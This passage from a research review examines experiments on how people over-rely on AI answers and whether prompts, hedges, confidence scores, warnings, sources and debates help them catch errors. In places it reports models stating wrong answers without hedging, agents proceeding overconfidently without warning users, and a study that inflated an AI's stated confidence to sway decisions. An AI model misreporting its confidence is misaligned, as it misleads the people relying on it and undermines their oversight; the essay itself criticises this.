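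A more specific prompt might direct people's attention to where the errors are. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans, and drafts based on those plans, for five writing tasks such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

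People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who had no prompt. The experiment therefore suggests that looking for assumptions works better than answering "what if" questions, but it doesn't show that either works better than no prompt.

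Even the comparison between the two prompts is in doubt. People who looked for assumptions were the most accurate in the main results, but the least accurate in the appendix analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks. There, their accuracy is 33%, against 52% for people without a prompt and 58% for those who answered "what if" questions. People also did better on tasks with errors in the appendix analysis, but worse in the main results. One possible explanation is that one analysis counted right answers as wrong. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent. Until they explain the mismatch, the evidence for the assumptions prompt is weak.

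People found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

Prompts about assumptions are still worth testing. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most defects because they never checked for a relevant risk, and a question about a particular step could suggest a risk to check. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed a person who had skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin. After the prompt, this person went back to one step and saw that the AI had assumed access to information that was not in the source.

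### Feedback on how people use the AI

Feedback between tasks can show people a habit in how they use an assistant, whereas steps that make them stop and think deal with one answer at a time. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only if they asked. After each problem, some of them saw a short LLM-written note about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The note also suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but did not tell them to ask for less help.

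People who saw these notes asked for the full answer on about 12% of the problems, compared with 17% for people who had the assistant without the notes. On a later test without AI, they solved about 66% of the problems, compared with 60% for the group without notes. People who had practised without AI solved 65%, so the notes seem to have prevented a small loss rather than produced a gain. Both effects are uncertain. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, both results would fall just short of significance.

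The notes seem to have worked by interrupting runs of requests for full answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with the notes as with the assistant alone. But after asking for one, people asked for the next one too in 56% of cases with the notes and 70% without them. Offering more points for relying less on the assistant made people use it less, but did not improve their test scores.

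The experiment did not test whether people caught the AI's errors, and the researchers had checked beforehand that the assistant's figures were correct. If the notes help, it will be because people who keep practising get better at recognising wrong answers.

### Annoyance, workarounds and lost time

Some forcing steps take so long that people would work faster without the AI. In Chen and Gero's experiment, people took an average of 3.2 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and about 6.6 with Think Multiplier. With each of the six frictions, they took longer on average than without AI. One participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

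The effort people spend operating an interface is unlikely to help them find errors. Hold Reveal required both hands, so one participant could not scroll through the text properly. Another said that when an answer disappeared, they thought about how to deal with the lost information instead of developing their ideas. These difficulties resemble the faint type that slowed people down without helping them solve more problems.

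People also get round steps they find pointless. Chen and Gero expected people to pad their prompts to reach the 20-word minimum, so they built a check for repetition. One participant still added long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back into the prompt. Some students in Tao and colleagues' experiment gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion. People outside a laboratory can also switch to another chatbot. Su and colleagues prevented people from pasting text from other windows, but few employers or schools could do that on every device.

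Forcing people to stop and think doesn't always annoy them. People reported more effort with Engage-to-Unlock than with the ordinary chatbot (5.2 compared with 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but they were not significantly more frustrated and did not find it more disruptive to their writing. The tutor may have helped by giving people something useful to do while they could not get finished text.

Rejecting good advice could be a more serious drawback, but the experiments that measured it found no clear increase. Students who wrote reasons accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, and none of the prompts in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment made people reject sound plans significantly more often. These results cover steps people take after seeing the AI's answer, so they are less reassuring about having people answer first, which may lead them to defend what they have already said.

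### When is a step worth its cost?

A forcing step is worthwhile if the errors it prevents do more harm than the time it takes and the good advice it causes people to reject. As before, let a be the probability that the AI is right, M the cost of an error that gets through, S the cost of spoiling a right answer and C the cost of the step for one answer. If the step raises the catch rate by g and the false overrule rate by h, it is worthwhile when

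(1 − a)·g·M − a·h·S > C

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, writing reasons raised the share of flawed suggestions that students rejected by 24 percentage points, and students did not reject more sound ones. It added about three minutes for eight suggestions, or 22 seconds each. Half the suggestions were flawed, so writing reasons prevented about 12 errors per 100 suggestions. The step was therefore worthwhile if accepting a flawed suggestion would lose a student more than about three minutes (22/0.12 seconds).

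Most AI advice is flawed less often than that. If only 5% of suggestions were flawed, all else being equal, accepting a flawed one would have to waste more than half an hour to justify requiring a reason. An invented reference in a published paper could easily waste that much time, but an awkward sentence would not. The estimate is optimistic, because people tend to check less carefully when errors are rare. It therefore makes little sense to require a reason for every suggestion, and more sense to require one where an error would have serious consequences or is especially likely.

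People who stop to think also need to know enough to find the error. Tao and colleagues warn that written reasons may mostly help students who already know the subject, which could widen the gap between them and their classmates. They could not test this because the activity was anonymous. The 2021 study raises a similar concern, since forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* found no sign that its feedback favoured such people, although it measured learning rather than error detection.

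A step that makes people stop and think can help at one stage of a task and be useless at another. One of Chen and Gero's participants had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting information, so a chatbot that kept asking questions got in the way. Many participants wanted to turn the friction on and off themselves. ChatGPT has offered a similar choice since July 2025 with Study Mode, which guides people through a problem instead of just answering it. Letting people choose would reduce annoyance, but it would not help people who feel sure of a wrong answer, because they have no reason to turn the friction on.

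### Do the effects last?

Even a step that works well at first may lose its effect through habituation, as people get used to it and respond less. Someone asked for a reason may think the first time but write a stock phrase by the hundredth. This is especially likely with a reliable AI, because almost every reason will be for accepting a sound answer, so the step will rarely seem useful.

The recent experiments are too short to show whether this happens. Su and colleagues, Chen and Gero, and Ghosh and colleagues each tested people in sessions of about an hour. Tao and colleagues' students judged only eight suggestions, and people in *Designing Against Deskilling* took the final test immediately after ten practice problems. Chen and Gero's participants used each friction for only one paragraph, but some still found a way around it.

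Research on phones gives some reason to think friction can work outside the laboratory. Chen and Gero cite work, including a long-term study by Haliburton and colleagues (2024), in which delays and similar obstacles led people to use technology more deliberately. But someone who pauses before opening an app only has to decide whether to use it. Checking an AI's answer takes more effort, so people may stop doing it sooner.

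Tao and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alshehri and colleagues in which students learned a method for working with AI and kept logs explaining why they had accepted or rejected its output. The students' writing became more fluent, and they reported thinking more critically about digital material. But the logs were only one part of the teaching, and the study did not measure how students responded to individual suggestions, so it can't show whether giving reasons helped them reject more of the AI's errors.

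## Does showing the AI's uncertainty help?

Making people justify every decision takes too much effort when most of an AI's answers are right. If an interface could show which answers are doubtful, people could focus on those.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be good in two different ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Researchers usually measure it by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gaps. With n answers in a group and N in total, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

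ECE = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence in the group − share of the group that is right|

A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

A model's confidence can also be good at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

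Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| Confidence the model reports | ECE | AUROC | Errors among the 20 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 4 (if 20 are picked at random) |
| 90% for 80 answers (72 right), 40% for 20 answers (8 right) | 0 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 95% for every right answer, 85% for every wrong one | 0.21 | 1.00 | 20 |

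Calibration helps people decide whether to use an AI at all. To decide which answers to check, they need discrimination, which is how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. If a model instead reports 85% confidence for all its wrong answers and only those, it is badly overconfident about them, but a user who learned this pattern could find every error.

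Showing the AI's uncertainty may also simply make people more likely to reject its answers, whether right or wrong.

### Where a confidence score comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to get a confidence score from an LLM: asking the model how sure it is, asking it the same question several times and seeing how often the answers agree, or reading the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote.

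The last method uses the probability that an LLM assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each word, Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, convert the average back into a probability and subtract it from one. The result is high when the model could easily have written something else. But the alternative may have been a synonym, so an improbable word doesn't necessarily indicate a doubtful fact.

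The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the answers tend to be too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Comparing repeated answers avoids this problem but takes more computation, because the model has to answer the same question several times.

Designers can show the AI's uncertainty as a number, a colour, a highlighted passage or a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". They can instead display a general warning that the AI makes mistakes.

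### What models' wording leaves out

Most chatbots show no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users lose this way. They asked 301 people to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. They then compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to participants.

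The models' confidence separated their correct answers from their incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, and those judging multiple-choice answers mostly overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their AUROC, which was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was.

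Steyvers and colleagues tested AI explanations that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the AI's answers when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct, and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation, since no participant received matched wording throughout.

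Even in those cases, people did not answer more questions correctly. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to improve on it. Someone who can look things up may benefit more from the same signal.

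These models are old, but newer ones also hedge too little for their wording to be a good guide to whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, and coded the hedges the models used without being asked. About 75% of wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. About 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. A user who checked only the hedged answers would have checked about 17% of all answers, which contained about a quarter of the errors.

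The models did little better when a question left out something essential. For example, the researchers changed "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" to "Of which tribe was this chief?" About a third of the time, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for complete questions. Yet they hedged these wrong answers about as rarely as wrong answers to complete questions.

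Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely and used the lowest reasoning settings, which may have discouraged hedging. They did not test the leading commercial models.

### "I'm not sure, but"

People rely less on a model's answer when it hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm completely sure it's". They still relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which hardly expresses confidence.

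Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* suggests first-person hedges to reduce overreliance, based on a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most of them saw answers from an AI that was right on half the questions. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

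| | Right when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | Wrong when the AI was right (false overrule rate) |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 33% | 12% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 44% | 8% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 52% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 33% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 48% | 17% |
| No AI | 65% | 22% |

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. As expected, people in each group rejected more wrong answers and more right ones when the answers were hedged. By my calculation from these rates, d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, stayed at about 1.3 in the first-person group and fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 in the impersonal group.

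The first-person group still did better than people whose AI never hedged, with 73% of their final answers right compared with 64%. They caught more errors even when an answer had no hedge, and did not reject more right answers. One possible reason is that people looked for better evidence when they saw a hedge. The first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

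Accuracy rose to 68% with impersonal hedges, but the gain could be due to chance, so the evidence for first-person wording is stronger. However, people were less willing to use the AI when it hedged in the first person, which gives companies a reason to avoid the more effective wording. People who answered without the AI got 74% right, and they did better on the questions the AI got wrong than any group that saw its answers.

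### Scores and highlights

A single hedge applies to a whole answer, even when only one of its claims is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps by giving 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. The answers came with no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on improbable words. Participants could also follow links and search the web.

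| | Catch rate | False overrule rate | Discrimination (d′), approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 53% | 18% | 1.0 |
| One score | 44% | 23% | 0.6 |
| Score for each step | 49% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Highlighted words | 42% | 12% | 1.0 |

No display made people more accurate. Highlighting significantly increased agreement with the AI, and judging by the rates, it did so whether the AI was right or wrong. The single score appears to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

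People who saw a diagram with a score for each step clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, even though the same model produced both the scores and the answer.

The displays may have failed to help because of the scores they showed. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the models' usual overconfidence, and each display used a different kind of score. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that these displays would help with better scores.

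Highlighting uncertain passages can reduce overreliance but also make people reject more right answers, as it did in a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a more encouraging study, in which programmers finished faster when the interface highlighted code they were likely to need to edit. Highlighting words the AI rated as improbable may be less useful, because those words may not need any changes.

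Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Most also saw a label indicating high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. High confidence raised the average rating of the answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5, and right answers were rated higher than wrong ones by the same amount. The label had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so a false "high confidence" label could cancel out the slightly lower rating people gave a wrong answer.

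Both effects are small, and participants only had to rate the answers, not act on them. Interviews with eight young AI users suggest that confidence scores can also be misunderstood. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

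### General warnings

A warning that an AI can make mistakes is easy to add and needs no confidence score. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a picture of a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples for them and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60/40 or 40/60 mix of colours. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

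In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute split 175 students into three groups. They told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third nothing about its accuracy. On the samples the AI got wrong, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, though Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes lowered errors on the samples the AI got wrong from about 30% to 17%.

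The third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and added a group without AI.

| | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Later errors on the AI's problem samples, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned, with AI | 32% | 1% | 15% |
| Not warned, with AI | 35% | 1% | 24% |
| Warned, never had AI | 4% | 3% | 6% |

This time the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on. Warned participants clearly overrelied on the AI. They made errors on its problem samples eight times as often as people without it, who could see the right answer for themselves. Across all 60 samples, people with the AI made about twice as many errors as people without it.

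Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped later, because warned participants no longer differed significantly from people who never had the AI's help, while unwarned participants still did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for lasting protection is weak.

Most participants with AI noticed that it made errors. These participants estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but still followed it on the samples it got wrong. A warning about samples with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells would have shown them which answers to check.

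### Exaggerating the AI's confidence

A designer might make an AI look surer than it is so that people don't ignore its good advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks, including dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. People marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then change their answer. The advice was presented as an AI's but was an average of earlier participants' answers. For half the people, the researchers exaggerated the advice's confidence, for example by changing 70% to 80%.

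According to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), exaggerating the AI's stated confidence raised people's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. People had tended to ignore advice given with 60% to 70% confidence, although it was generally better than their own judgement. The gains were largest on the tasks where the AI was most accurate.

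Exaggerating the AI's stated confidence made it less well calibrated but kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC, which depends only on that order, did not change. People did better because they accepted more advice, not because they could better tell which advice was wrong. If the advice were worse than their own judgement, exaggerating its confidence would make them do worse.

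The ethical objection to exaggerating confidence is that the designer gives people false information to influence their decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and do not propose it for practical use. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that some mistakes are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision. But a person can hardly take responsibility for a decision when someone has falsified the number they used to make it. Exaggeration may also reduce trust once people discover an error. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people lost more trust in a chatbot when it had given a wrong answer with high confidence.

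### Confident errors and constant warnings

The hardest errors to flag are those the model makes with high confidence. If it repeats the same false claim every time, comparing its answers will show perfect agreement. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that agreement-based uncertainty is lowest on these errors. It also warns that readers may assume unhighlighted passages have been checked. A display could therefore make a confident error more convincing than it would be without one.

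In the imaginary model with an AUROC of 0.75, 12 of the 20 errors had 40% confidence and eight had 90%. Suppose a user who can't see the confidence scores catches 40% of the errors in each group, or eight in total. A user who sees the scores checks the 40%-confidence answers more carefully and catches 60% of their errors, but checks the 90%-confidence answers less carefully and catches only 10%. The total is still eight (7.2 plus 0.8), but the user now misses more of the high-confidence errors. Showing the scores helps only if the extra errors people catch among the low-confidence answers outnumber the extra ones they miss among the high-confidence answers.

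A second opinion can help with confident errors if it comes from a source that does not make the same mistakes. The traffic-light ratings that helped doctors judge ChatGPT's advice came from three other models. People may also spot a problem when answers or explanations conflict. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a further difficulty with AI agents that act on their own. The model itself repeatedly decides whether to verify a result or ask for help, and if it is overconfident at one of those points, it may carry on without warning the user.

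Flagging more answers would catch more of the errors the AI makes confidently, but a warning on every answer doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as that of the model that always reports 80%. Such a warning can make people more suspicious of every answer, so that they reject some good advice, or they can learn to ignore it. Chatbots already carry notices that they make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that users often accept wrong answers anyway.

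Even selective warnings become less informative as models improve. The imaginary model gave low confidence to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. When it is right 80% of the time, 12 of every 20 warnings are on wrong answers. If accuracy rises and those two rates stay the same, that share falls to about one in four at 95% accuracy and one in 17 at 99%. A user who follows up each warning will then mostly find nothing wrong, so designers would do best to reserve warnings, as they would required reasons, for answers where an error is especially likely or serious.

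## Do contradictions, counterarguments and sources help?

A contradiction shows readers where to start looking for a mistake, whereas a general warning leaves them to find it themselves. If a chatbot writes that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and then that Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, the two statements can't both be true. Readers can see this by comparing the numbers, without needing a view about how reliable AI is in general.

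People who reason alone often notice errors through this kind of conflict. Designers can try to create one in several ways, but each has a weakness.

| What the reader sees | What they have to settle | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements in one explanation that can't both be true | Which one is wrong | Many wrong explanations are consistent |
| Different answers from several models, or from one model asked twice | Which answer to believe | The models may share a mistake |
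| An argument for the opposite answer | Which argument is better | The wrong side may be more persuasive |
| A question | The answer, and whether it fits what the AI wrote | The reader may not know enough to answer |
| Links or quotations | Whether they support the AI's answer | The reader may not look at them |

### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

LLMs usually explain their answers, which ought to give readers a chance to spot mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each. A fictional LLM called Theta answered every question and got half of them right. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search the web themselves.

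| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False overrule rate | Discrimination (d′), approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.2 |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 0.1 |

These figures are poor because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When Theta gave only an answer, participants accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so d′ is negative.

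Explanations led people to accept more answers, right and wrong. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. Participants found the two equally convincing, rating Theta's justification 5.52 on a seven-point scale when it explained a right answer and 5.51 when it explained a wrong one. If readers can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, they may still accept more answers because they take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI knows the subject. In comments afterwards, 28 participants said they had rejected answers that came without an explanation.

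Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave only an answer, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 71% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, the figure was 28% for both.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction, including the one about Brazil. Participants caught 30% of these errors, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent and about 27% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem mostly to have undone the harm of adding an explanation.

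The researchers did not plant these contradictions at random, and the three questions may have been easier than the other nine. None of the explanations for right answers contained a slip, so the experiment also can't show what happens when one does. That matters because one of the researchers' suggestions is to have software find and highlight contradictions. Such software would also highlight slips in the explanations of right answers, and some readers might then reject those answers.

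A user can also look for contradictions by questioning a chatbot further. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One asked whether Tesla had introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded, and ChatGPT gave the car's date as 2008 and later as 2006. The participant noticed, checked the facts one by one in three more exchanges and got the right answer. But this was unusual. When participants repeated their tasks using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong", they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

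### Links that people don't open

In the main experiment, adding links to a bare answer helped people catch more errors and reject fewer correct answers. People opened a link only 26% of the time when links were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. They caught 37% of errors when they opened a link and 24% when they didn't. Opening links may have helped, but people who open them may also be more careful in general.

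Even people who opened a link accepted most of the wrong answers. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so this was a favourable test of whether sources help. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support their answers or do not exist.

Links that nobody opens can make an answer look better supported than it is. When Theta was wrong, adding links to a bare answer raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. One participant wrote that when Theta supplied sources, "I felt the answers were more credible".

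Whether to show an explanation beside the links depends on how accurate the AI is. With links alone, people caught more errors but also rejected more right answers. If those rates stay the same and every mistake matters equally, links alone lead to higher overall accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, adding the explanation raises overall accuracy, but people miss more of the AI's errors.

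### Evidence without a verdict

In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims. Those who read an LLM's explanations worked faster than those who read search results and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to accept wrong explanations. Showing people both was no better than showing search results alone. With only 16 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

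*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output help people judge accuracy. Participants judged whether sentences from Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. The fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and given a verdict and a confidence score. Ten groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main results cover 280 sentences to which the fact-checker gave low confidence scores. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

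| What people saw | Catch rate | False overrule rate | Discrimination (d′), approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.9 |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.2 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | about 45% | 14% | 1.0 |

The 45% is an estimate from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts rejected the fewest correct verdicts, but they did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. People who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 67.3% for unaided people.

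The interface warned people in several places that the information could mislead them. Jain and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did worse when the AI was wrong.

Quotations may work better because they leave readers to decide for themselves what the evidence implies about the sentence. The quotations could also be sound when the AI's conclusion was wrong. Selecting them seems to have mattered, since people who saw only raw search results were right 68.7% of the time, about the same as people without help.

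This advantage depends on the AI being wrong fairly often. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would judge more sentences correctly with the AI's reasoning and verdicts once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But there would then be little reason to ask people about every sentence. Jain and colleagues instead accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and gave people the remaining sentences, along with search results and quotations. With several people voting on each of those sentences, this arrangement was 91.3% accurate overall, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help.

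Part of that gain probably came from practice, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join again. In a later round, practised participants working alone judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly. Search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

### Arguments for both answers

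In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that people judge evidence less one-sidedly when they consider the opposite conclusion. An LLM can write the case for that conclusion, either as a devil's advocate arguing against another model's answer or in a debate between two copies of a model, with a person as judge.

An argument against a right answer is also a kind of false contradiction. When Si and colleagues showed people explanations for both sides, people accepted fewer wrong answers but, according to Jain and colleagues, also rejected more right ones. Jain and colleagues tested a simple debate by showing one group two full outputs from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This group was right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help. The debate made no clear difference to people's accuracy,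 whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong. People may have ignored the debate, which had twice as much text as any other display.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 alone was right on 75% of the questions.

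Reading both arguments did help on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. People who read both moved less towards the model's original answer, and there was no clear sign that this depended on whether the answer was right. The probabilities they gave for their final answers were also less accurate. Reading a case for each side may have made them more sceptical in general without making them much better at telling which side was right.

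Across both groups, people caught 72 of GPT-3.5's 192 errors (38%) and gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions it had got right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got contradictory statements from it, combined facts from several replies, or did both. Persistent questioning can therefore expose errors, but it did so for only about a fifth of the 192.

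A longer debate gave better results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). People first chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. In one group, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements over three rounds. In another, people questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which was as likely to be false as true. Everyone then chose again.

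| | One AI advocate (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51% | 41% |
| Right after | 49% | 58% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20% | 21% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 23% | 4% |
| Average confidence before and after | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

About the same share of people changed from wrong to right whether they heard a debate or only one advocate, but far fewer changed from right to wrong after a debate. Hearing the other side seems mainly to have kept people who already had the right answer from being persuaded of the wrong one. People who heard only one advocate became much surer of their answers without becoming more accurate.

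The debate group improved, but only from below the 50% expected from guessing to 53 out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing. Still, people in the group were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it, while only four of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it.

In another group, people discussed the question with each other after reading a debate. Their confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

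The results may be mixed because only some debates give people facts they can use. Carro and colleagues report that earlier debates helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, but that short debates about difficult reading passages did not help. In one of their own debates, one side argued falsely that supersonic passenger flight had never become workable. The other side could point out that Concorde entered service in 1976, which is hard to explain away. In a dispute over contract law, a novice may have no comparable fact to rely on. Carro and colleagues did not have experts verify their statements, and some disputes may have been less clear-cut than the one about Concorde.

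### Questions for the reader

An AI can also ask a question instead of making an argument. In the 2023 paper "Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me", Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether arguments about divisive topics were logically valid. People spotted more of the flawed arguments when an AI phrased its hints as questions than when it stated them as explanations. The AI was always right, so the experiment showed that questions can be a good way to pass on correct advice, but it did not test whether they help people resist an AI that is wrong.

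*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same project, describes an experiment that did. The researchers paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, in the same specialist fields as before. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

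The AI's questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not. Despite some 16 hours of research, both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer.

The questions themselves were part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 suggested for checking its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A model that can't locate its own mistake is unlikely to suggest questions that reveal it. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research properly.

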